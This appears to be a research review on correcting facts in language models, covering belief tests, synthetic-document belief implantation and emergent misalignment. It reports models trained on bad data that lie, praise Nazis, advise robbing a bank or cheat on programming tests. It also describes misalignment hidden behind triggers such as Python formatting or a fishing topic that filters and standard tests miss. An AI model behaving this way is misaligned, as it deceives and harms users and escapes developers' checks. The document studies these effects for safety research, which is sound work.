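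JNO uses logical rules to generate the facts that an edit implies and edits them along with the original one, so the model doesn't have to infer them. The researchers gave the competing methods the same lists of facts. In the chief scientist example, JNO could write the new birthplace directly into the weights, but only if the rules had generated it.

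## Whether a corrected answer changes what the model does

Writing a fact into a model's weights doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Suppose a developer has trained the brain model until it answers "virtually all of it". One user then asks it to check an advertisement for a pill that unlocks the other 90% of the brain, and another insists that the ten percent figure is right. The correction could achieve any of three things:

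| Achievement | What would show it | In the brain example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The model gives the true answer, or ranks it above the false one, in several wordings | It answers "virtually all of it" |
| Dependent decision | The model gets a task right when the result depends on the fact and the prompt doesn't ask for it | It flags the advertisement's claim |
| Durable belief | The model keeps using the fact after a challenge, long reasoning or an instruction to doubt it | It holds its answer against the second user |

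"Belief" here is shorthand for a pattern of behavior. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the shorthand is useful by inferring a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and using it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. This worked for highly capable models, and more capable models were generally more predictable.

Models often fail to act on facts they can state. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside routine requests such as writing tasks. GPT-5.1 corrected 289 claims when they were presented alone, but failed to correct 259 of those when they appeared inside a task. Across the eight models, this failure rate ranged from 19% to 90%. The requests discouraged unsolicited comments, so some of the failures are obedience to that instruction.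 The researchers also tried up to ten requests per claim, so the rate for a single request may be lower.

### A game that depends on one fact

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) built a game to measure dependent decisions. They first trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". A control model received the same text in the same order, except that these statements named the true capital. For some models, a second control repeated the truthful training with a different random seed to show how much two truthful models differ by chance. None of the training text mentioned the game.

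The game has eight cards with city names: the true capital, the false one from training and six others. A program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" Each card has a code of seven binary digits, one per question, with a 1 if the card's city is among the four in that question and a 0 if it isn't. The program picks the card whose code differs from the model's answers in the fewest places. Any two codes differ in exactly four places, so the program still finds the right card if the model gets one question wrong. The program always uses the same rule, so it can pick a different card only if the model's answers change.

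To read an answer, the program compares each group $S$ with the other four cards, $S^c$:

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\ell(S) - \ell(S^c)]\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false" when the question concerns that group. The answer counts as yes if $p$ is at least 0.5. The subtraction cancels any general bias towards either word.

The true and false capitals are on the same side in three of the seven questions, so the right answer is the same whichever one the model takes to be the capital. The capitals are on opposite sides in the other four. The false card can beat the true one only if at least three of those four answers favor it, or if two do and it wins the tie-break.

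These are the results for four of the eight models, after 1,000 added statements per country:

| Model | Prefers false capital when asked | Game picks false capital, control | Game picks false capital, false training | Games won, control | Games won, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
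| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

Models that almost always preferred the false capital in direct questions seldom acted on it in the game. One reason may be that the truth was still available to them. For example, the training text for the two smallest Qwen models also contained 465 true statements about each country.

A model's answer may also depend on whether it writes the fact down before using it. When asked only for the currency of Chile's capital, one model trained on falsehoods correctly answered the Chilean peso. When told to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "euro". Only four prompts met the researchers' conditions for this comparison, so it shows that the effect exists but gives little evidence of how common it is.

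The reverse mismatch is more worrying for someone checking a correction. With only 500 false statements per country, Qwen2.5 0.5B still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one. The average between two truthful models was 3 such boards. In these 15 cases, the true capital's advantage over the false one had shrunk from a factor of about 100 million per token to about 1.2, but a test that checks only which answer ranks first would have missed the change.

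### Right answers and lost games

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair the damage. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on text in which false statements replaced all the true ones about 11 countries, giving each country another country's capital. Next they trained it on the true statements for 2,048 updates. They gave the same correction to a matched model that had never learned the falsehoods.

After the correction, the models that had learned the falsehoods preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons, but they won only 10.8% of games, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from random picks. Control models given the same correction won 88.4%. The first group had won 81–94% of games before the correction, so most of the damage to their decisions came from the correction rather than from learning the falsehoods.

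In most games, the old false capital no longer guided the choices. On 696 of 825 boards, the model preferred the true capital in all five direct wordings, but the game still ended on a wrong card. Only 25 boards ended on the old false capital, when random errors would have produced about 100. The models' yes-or-no answers had become almost useless, because the models answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was right and 49.0% of those where it was wrong.

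On questions that put both capitals on the same side, the models were right only 39.1% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the corrected controls. The overall figures imply that the models were right about 59% of the time when the capitals were on different sides. This pattern would arise if the correction had mainly taught the models to reject any group containing the old false capital, because they would then tend to be right when the capitals were apart and wrong when they were together. Tian and Rizoiu did not test this explanation.

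More training of any kind might have caused the loss, so they also continued both kinds of model on text that never mentioned the target countries. Let $G$ be the percentage of games won, with $P$ for models that had learned the falsehoods and $A$ for the controls:

$$\Delta = \big(G_P^{\text{corrected}} - G_P^{\text{other text}}\big) - \big(G_A^{\text{corrected}} - G_A^{\text{other text}}\big)$$

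A negative value means that correction, compared with other training, lowered the first group's scores more than the controls' scores. The three runs gave −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points. In the second run, the other text alone appears to have lowered the misinformed model's score by about 20 points or more, so some of the fragility in that run was unrelated to the corrective statements.

These correction experiments used one small model and three runs, each with its own random seed and set of capitals. Tian and Rizoiu started with nine combinations of model and type of fact. Six were unusable because the models couldn't play the game well enough even before learning any falsehoods. In two more, including capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, some or all of the truthful controls also fell below the required standard after correction. Only one combination therefore links the loss to the earlier falsehoods.

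Another experiment in the same paper, in which the false statements were added alongside true ones, had a much better outcome. Correction raised preference for the true capital to 98.8%, and the models still won 82.7% of games, down from 88.8%. They did better than the controls in some runs and worse in others. Keeping the true statements may have protected the models, but the experiments also differed in other ways, such as which false capital each country was given.

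Even here, the correction was weaker than it appeared from the models' direct answers. The true capital typically led the false one by 4.5–5.1 on a logarithmic scale in the corrected models, compared with 12.9–16.8 in the controls. When the researchers told the models to use the false capital, the corrected models did so on 125 of 165 boards and the controls on 72.

### A false story without its false number

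The capital experiments change one word at a time, whereas real misinformation usually combines several claims. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook users claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken some kind of legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on these posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, with three training runs for each. They asked each trained model 12 questions about the fires, ten of which didn't mention arson. The models trained on the false posts reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183, while others gave 13 or 133, so a developer who searched for 183 would have missed more than half of the false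 reports.

Another experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Training text that said "arrests for arson" led models to report such arrests in 58% of answers, even when it gave the correct number, 24. Text that correctly described charges but gave the wrong number never led models to report arrests. Each condition had only 12 answers, but the difference was large and appeared in all three runs.

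As training continued, the models gave the false count of 183 less often, falling from 22 of 48 replies to 3, but decisions that depended on the count didn't improve. Tian and Rizoiu checked each reply against two cut-offs, 50 and 100, both above the true count of 24. Wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86, because an answer of 133 is above both cut-offs, just as 183 is. Errors also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68, so the false posts weren't the only cause. The models were trained on the corrected posts instead of the false ones, so this case doesn't show whether a later correction would have removed the story.

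### Implanting a fact with synthetic documents

If short statements correct only the model's direct answer, a developer can present the fact in more context. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and papers that take a chosen fact for granted. The developer then trains the target model to predict this text, as in pretraining.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with prompting and with AlphaEdit, the weight-editing method related to MEMIT. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it was true and had a model plan, write and revise 40,000 varied documents set in that world. They added the same number of ordinary web texts and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. The documents cost about $80 per fact.

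They implanted 24 false facts, ranging from plausible versions of recent news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They then measured belief depth in three ways:

- Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. A model that has learned to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F might write that temperature into the code for a smart oven.
- Robustness is whether the fact survives criticism, debate with another model or an instruction to reason from first principles.
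- Internal representation is whether truth probes classify the implanted statement as true.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It is designed for short facts with one subject and one object, and the researchers had to break each story into single sentences, so the result is weaker evidence about one-line corrections. A persuasive prompt made the model use the fact in related tasks, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. With synthetic documents, the model used the facts in related tasks and kept to them when challenged, except for the most implausible ones. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

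Success depended heavily on how plausible the claim already was to the original model. This is encouraging for corrections, because the truth often has some support before training, as with the brain model's 0.30. The variety of the documents also mattered. Training on 40,000 paraphrases of one description worked about as well as training on 40,000 varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for indirect uses. Training on thousands of rewordings of "people use virtually all of their brain" might therefore correct the model's answer without making it flag the advertisement.

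Correction data that repeat a myth to reject it could also backfire. Slocum and colleagues found that notices marking the documents as false weakened the implanted belief only for the most implausible facts. However, those documents still supported the false claim throughout, unlike a good debunking article.

The method has side effects. When models were trained without the web texts and a special marker at the start of each document, they brought up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found that the method also made models more likely to call invented things real. When asked whether made-up rivers, minerals and companies were real, the original Qwen3 8B gave "real" an average probability of 0.008, while models trained on documents about one false fact gave it 0.343.

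### Facts supplied in the prompt

Training on synthetic documents requires a new run for each fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one model to accept any fact placed in a marked field of its prompt. They used training documents covering thousands of facts, each preceded by the fact it assumed. They then put new false facts in the field.

A response counted as showing belief only if it acted on the fact without naming the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the share of such responses rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The original model also often acted on the fact, but it nearly always named the prompt as the source. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters changed less. It came to follow about 90% of the facts, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt.

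The belief was weaker when users challenged it. After a user twice said that reliable sources contradicted the fact, the trained model maintained it in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt raised the trained model's rate to 55%. Models trained on documents about that single fact maintained it even more often.

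### What a belief test can establish

Direct questions can show that a model will state a claim as fact, but not whether it is only pretending that the claim is true. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false claim was true, it usually answered open-ended and multiple-choice questions as if the claim were true. It did so less often when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning.

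Tasks that depend on a fact are harder to pass by repeating a sentence, and success shows that the fact affects what the model does. It doesn't show that the effect will last, since prompted models passed such tasks and then conceded in debate. Failure is also ambiguous. Without the truthful controls, losses in the capital games could have been mistaken for lingering belief in the false capitals.

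Challenging a corrected answer tests its durability only against the arguments and instructions researchers try. A model could also pass by becoming stubborn in general. To distinguish stubbornness from belief, a developer would need to check that the model still gives up other claims when they are wrong.

Probing a model's activations avoids relying on what it writes, but the result depends on the probe. Ordinary truth probes classified most of Slocum and colleagues' implanted falsehoods as true. The researchers then trained stricter probes on a smaller Llama model, with implanted falsehoods among the training examples. These probes could identify all but the most plausible implanted falsehoods. However, the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does, so the probes may have detected traces of that style rather than disbelief in the model.

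Sutradhar and Roger used a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they point towards. They counted how many of the top ten words were ones such as "false" and "mistaken". Just after a false fact in the prompt, the average count was 0.53 in the original model and 0.01 in the trained one, where it was about the same as after a true fact. But in the model without reinforcement learning, the lens readings barely correlated with which facts the model maintained when the user objected. A low reading is evidence that the model isn't marking the statement as false, but it is a poor predictor of how firmly the model will hold a particular fact.

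Any of these tests becomes less trustworthy once developers train on it. Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to penalize any mention of the prompt, including in the model's reasoning. They acknowledge that the model may have learned to stop mentioning its source without believing the fact any more than before.

Behavioral tests of a belief may not reveal how it will affect later training, even if the model passes all of them. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on programming tests as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model endorsed this view in direct questions, related tasks and debates. The researchers hoped it would then learn to cheat on the tests without becoming misaligned in other ways, which was the result when they put the same idea in the prompt during training. But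 after the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

The documents did steer later training when they linked cheating to ethical stances that the model did not already associate with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that adding a new association is easier than overriding an old one. Factual corrections may work differently because these documents taught an attitude, but correcting a familiar myth also requires overriding an old association.

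## Training a model on answers it disbelieves

A correction can contradict what a model represents as true for several reasons. The label may be wrong, as when training replaces the answer that people use virtually all of their brain with the myth that they use ten percent. The facts may have changed, as when OpenAI got a new chief scientist. Or the correction may be right and the model wrong, as would be the case if a truth probe scored the ten percent myth as true. In all these cases, the model may learn to state the new answer while still representing the old one as true.

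Such training may also change how the model behaves on other subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on one narrow kind of bad answer produces harmful behavior on unrelated questions.

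Incorrect advice has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 wrong answers, one set for each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Correct answers in the same subjects did not make the model misaligned. But much of the bad advice would hurt anyone who followed it, so the misalignment could have come from the advice being harmful rather than false.

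### Harmless answers at five levels of wrongness

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested falsehoods with no harmful content, drawn from school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. A model wrote wrong answers to questions in each domain, then rewrote them three times to make them more wrong. GPT-4.1 mini rated every version, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, one answer at the lowest level was Madrid, and one at the highest was that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

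The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B separately on each level, and on correct answers as a control. Then they asked it open questions unrelated to the training, and a judge model counted the misaligned responses. After training on mathematics, the share of misaligned responses rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst, with little loss of general ability.

Misalignment also correlated with how strongly the original model had preferred the true answer to the trained one on multiple-choice questions. The correlation was above 0.8 in all four domains on Betley and colleagues' questions, and above 0.7 on a second set from the UK AI Security Institute. Each domain had only five levels, so each correlation is based on few data points.

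The model disbelieves an absurd answer more than a slightly wrong one, so this experiment can't separate the effect of disbelief from that of absurdity. Wang and colleagues also found a different pattern, in which subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Their scoring method may explain this pattern. They scored satirical answers as incoherent and replaced them with new samples, and the models trained on obvious errors gave more satirical answers.

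### One false fact at a time

A second experiment came closer to ordinary knowledge updates. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts that the original model clearly represented as true, such as the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum. For each fact, they built a training set from 120 everyday questions, including requests for pub-quiz questions and advice on phone roaming in Paris. The answers assumed the false version of the fact, which for Brexit was that Britain had voted to remain. A control set used the true version.

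After training, every model asserted its false fact. To measure how much of the old belief remained, the researchers scored true and false statements about the fact with a truth probe and computed

$$b = \frac{\bar s_{\text{true}} - \bar s_{\text{false}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar s_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{false}}$ are the average scores of the true and false statements, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. The researchers call $b$ the surviving belief in the true fact. When $b$ is large, the true statements still score well above the false ones on average, and when it is below zero, the false statements now score higher.

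Models with more surviving belief were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 0.77 on the second set. The 0.96 figure excludes a false fact about Pluto, which caused more misalignment than its surviving belief predicted. Models trained on the true versions gave concerning answers at about the same rate as the original model, so training on a single subject was not enough to cause the misalignment.

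### The same falsehood inside a coherent story

How the researchers produced the false answers also mattered. In the "instructed" version, they prompted the model writing the answers to respond incorrectly about the subject, always based on the false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false. In the "immersive" version, they used a prompt to describe a world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences, and to tell the model that it knew this was true.

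Immersive answers caused less misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts and left most models with a surviving belief score below zero. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a coherent story gives the model a world to believe in, so what it says conflicts less with what it represents as true. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that varied documents set in a false world implant beliefs that models use and defend.

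Belief can't be the whole explanation, though, because misalignment rose faster with the instructed answers even when the surviving belief was the same. The researchers removed both prompts before training, so the trained model never saw an instruction to lie, and any difference had to come from the answers themselves.

The answers may have carried traces of deliberate lying. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, describe earlier work in which a model picked up another model's traits by training on its output, even when that output was only numbers. Here the model trained on answers it had written while acting as a liar. Such traces would help explain the gap between the two versions, but not why misalignment was so closely related to surviving belief among facts with the same lying instruction.

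Content filters did not detect the difference because they screen for harmful text, and neither version contained much of it. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false-fact set, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.25%. The same filters flagged 76–99% of the answers in sets of bad medical and financial advice.

The researchers also tried persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. Scores on these vectors distinguished false answers from true ones but were similar for the two false versions. Only the sycophancy score differed consistently between those versions across the seven facts the researchers examined individually, and that difference may simply reflect the compliant style that the lying instruction produced.

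### From disbelief to misalignment

The case for a risk to knowledge updates depends on four claims:

1. Before training, the model represents the new answer as false. The researchers checked this with a probe. They rejected events from after the model's training data ended, because it had no belief about them to contradict.
2. After training, the model states the new answer but still represents the old one as true. This happened to very different degrees across the 12 facts.
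3. The conflict between statement and belief causes the misalignment. The correlations support this, as does the comparison of the two versions, but no experiment changed the belief while leaving the training answers alone.
4. A true update that the model disbelieves creates the same conflict. Nobody tested this. The true controls taught facts that the model already accepted.

The conflict also differed between the experiments. With single facts, misalignment was highest where the probe still separated truth from falsehood. Across the five levels of wrongness, the probe separated the two less well as misalignment rose, and only the multiple-choice probabilities still favored the truth. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call both patterns internal inconsistency, but the same probe reading would indicate a high risk of misalignment in one experiment and a low risk in the other.

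A developer could help settle the matter by taking a model with an outdated belief about who OpenAI's chief scientist is and training it on honestly written answers that name the new one. This correction should cause some misalignment if disbelief alone is enough to cause it, and none if the cause is the way a liar writes. With a true update, the model can also learn a coherent story about when and why the job changed hands.

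Wang and colleagues offer another explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Training on bad answers strengthens the malicious characters because they make those answers more probable, so the model also picks up their other behavior. The researchers found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they call a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models made them less misaligned.

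The two explanations are compatible. A dishonest character explains well why an assistant would give an answer the model represents as false, but if the model comes to represent the answer as true, an honest character explains it just as well. In the single-domain experiments, the traits that grew most were dishonesty, overconfidence and a tendency to manipulate. Betley and colleagues' work also supports this account. Training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment on standard tests when users in the training data had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security.

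However, emergently misaligned models don't represent all their falsehoods as false. Sturgeon and colleagues found that in a Llama 3.3 70B model misaligned in this way, truth-probe scores for falsehoods that denied or endorsed historical atrocities had risen by 0.28, compared with 0.05 in their role-playing models. When challenged, the misaligned model defended misaligned falsehoods 56% of the time and ordinary truths 35%. It hadn't been trained on these falsehoods, so a conflict between its beliefs and the answers it was trained on could still have started the misalignment. The training also rotated the direction that separates true from false, so a measure such as surviving belief can depend on whether researchers fit the probe before or after training.

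### Restoring a misaligned model with correct data

A small amount of correct data can reverse much of the damage. Wang and colleagues gave the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code 35 more training steps of four examples each. Secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. After longer training, the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the model given secure code. Correct data on another subject may therefore suppress the broad misalignment without undoing the specific behavior the model was trained on. If a model was trained on a false fact, such data might leave that fact in place.

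Askin and colleagues found that subject and task mattered little. They misaligned models with one of 12 kinds of data, such as medical advice or summaries of sports texts, then repaired them with good answers of each kind. Most combinations brought misalignment close to zero. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports near-complete reversal on average even with multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

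Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared correction with deletion. The starting data for Qwen2.5 14B were half bad medical advice and half ordinary chat, and after training on them the model gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time. Epifano then changed some of the bad answers before training a fresh copy:

| Change to the bad answers | A quarter changed | Half changed |
|---|---|---|
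| Deleted | 26.8% | 26.3% |
| Replaced with correct answers | 19.5% | 14.1% |

Rewording a tenth of the bad answers without correcting them left the rate at 29.6%, so new wording alone doesn't seem to help. Replacing bad answers also improved the model's answers to new medical questions more than deleting them did.

Epifano also tried repairing the model after it had trained on the bad advice. With 107 more steps of training, correct answers to the same medical questions lowered the rate from 28.5% to 2.4%, and correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%. Ordinary chat data lowered it only to 14.9%. The repaired models still gave worse medical answers than the original model. Each result is an average over three runs of a very small adapter, so the gains may not hold when developers train all the weights.

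### Repairs that hide the problem

Some repairs look more durable than they are. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated training on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, a repaired model became misaligned again after they returned to risky advice. They conclude that the apparent rapid repair was largely an effect of length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes more narrowly that safe examples still repaired the model when lengths were similar, but the repair did not last. Epifano's comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because the answers in the three repair sets had roughly similar total lengths.

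A repair can also work less well on prompts that resemble the bad training data than on ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and honest conversations. Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts almost disappeared. When asked to format its answer as Python code, the model gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time.

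Mixing good and bad data from the start left a much larger hidden problem. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary prompts, but 22.3% of the time with the Python format. A developer whose correction data contain some bad answers among many good ones is in a similar position, although ordinary label errors are less one-sided than code that is always insecure.

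A topic alone can trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe dishes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA matched the original model's, so a standard truthfulness test would not have revealed the problem.
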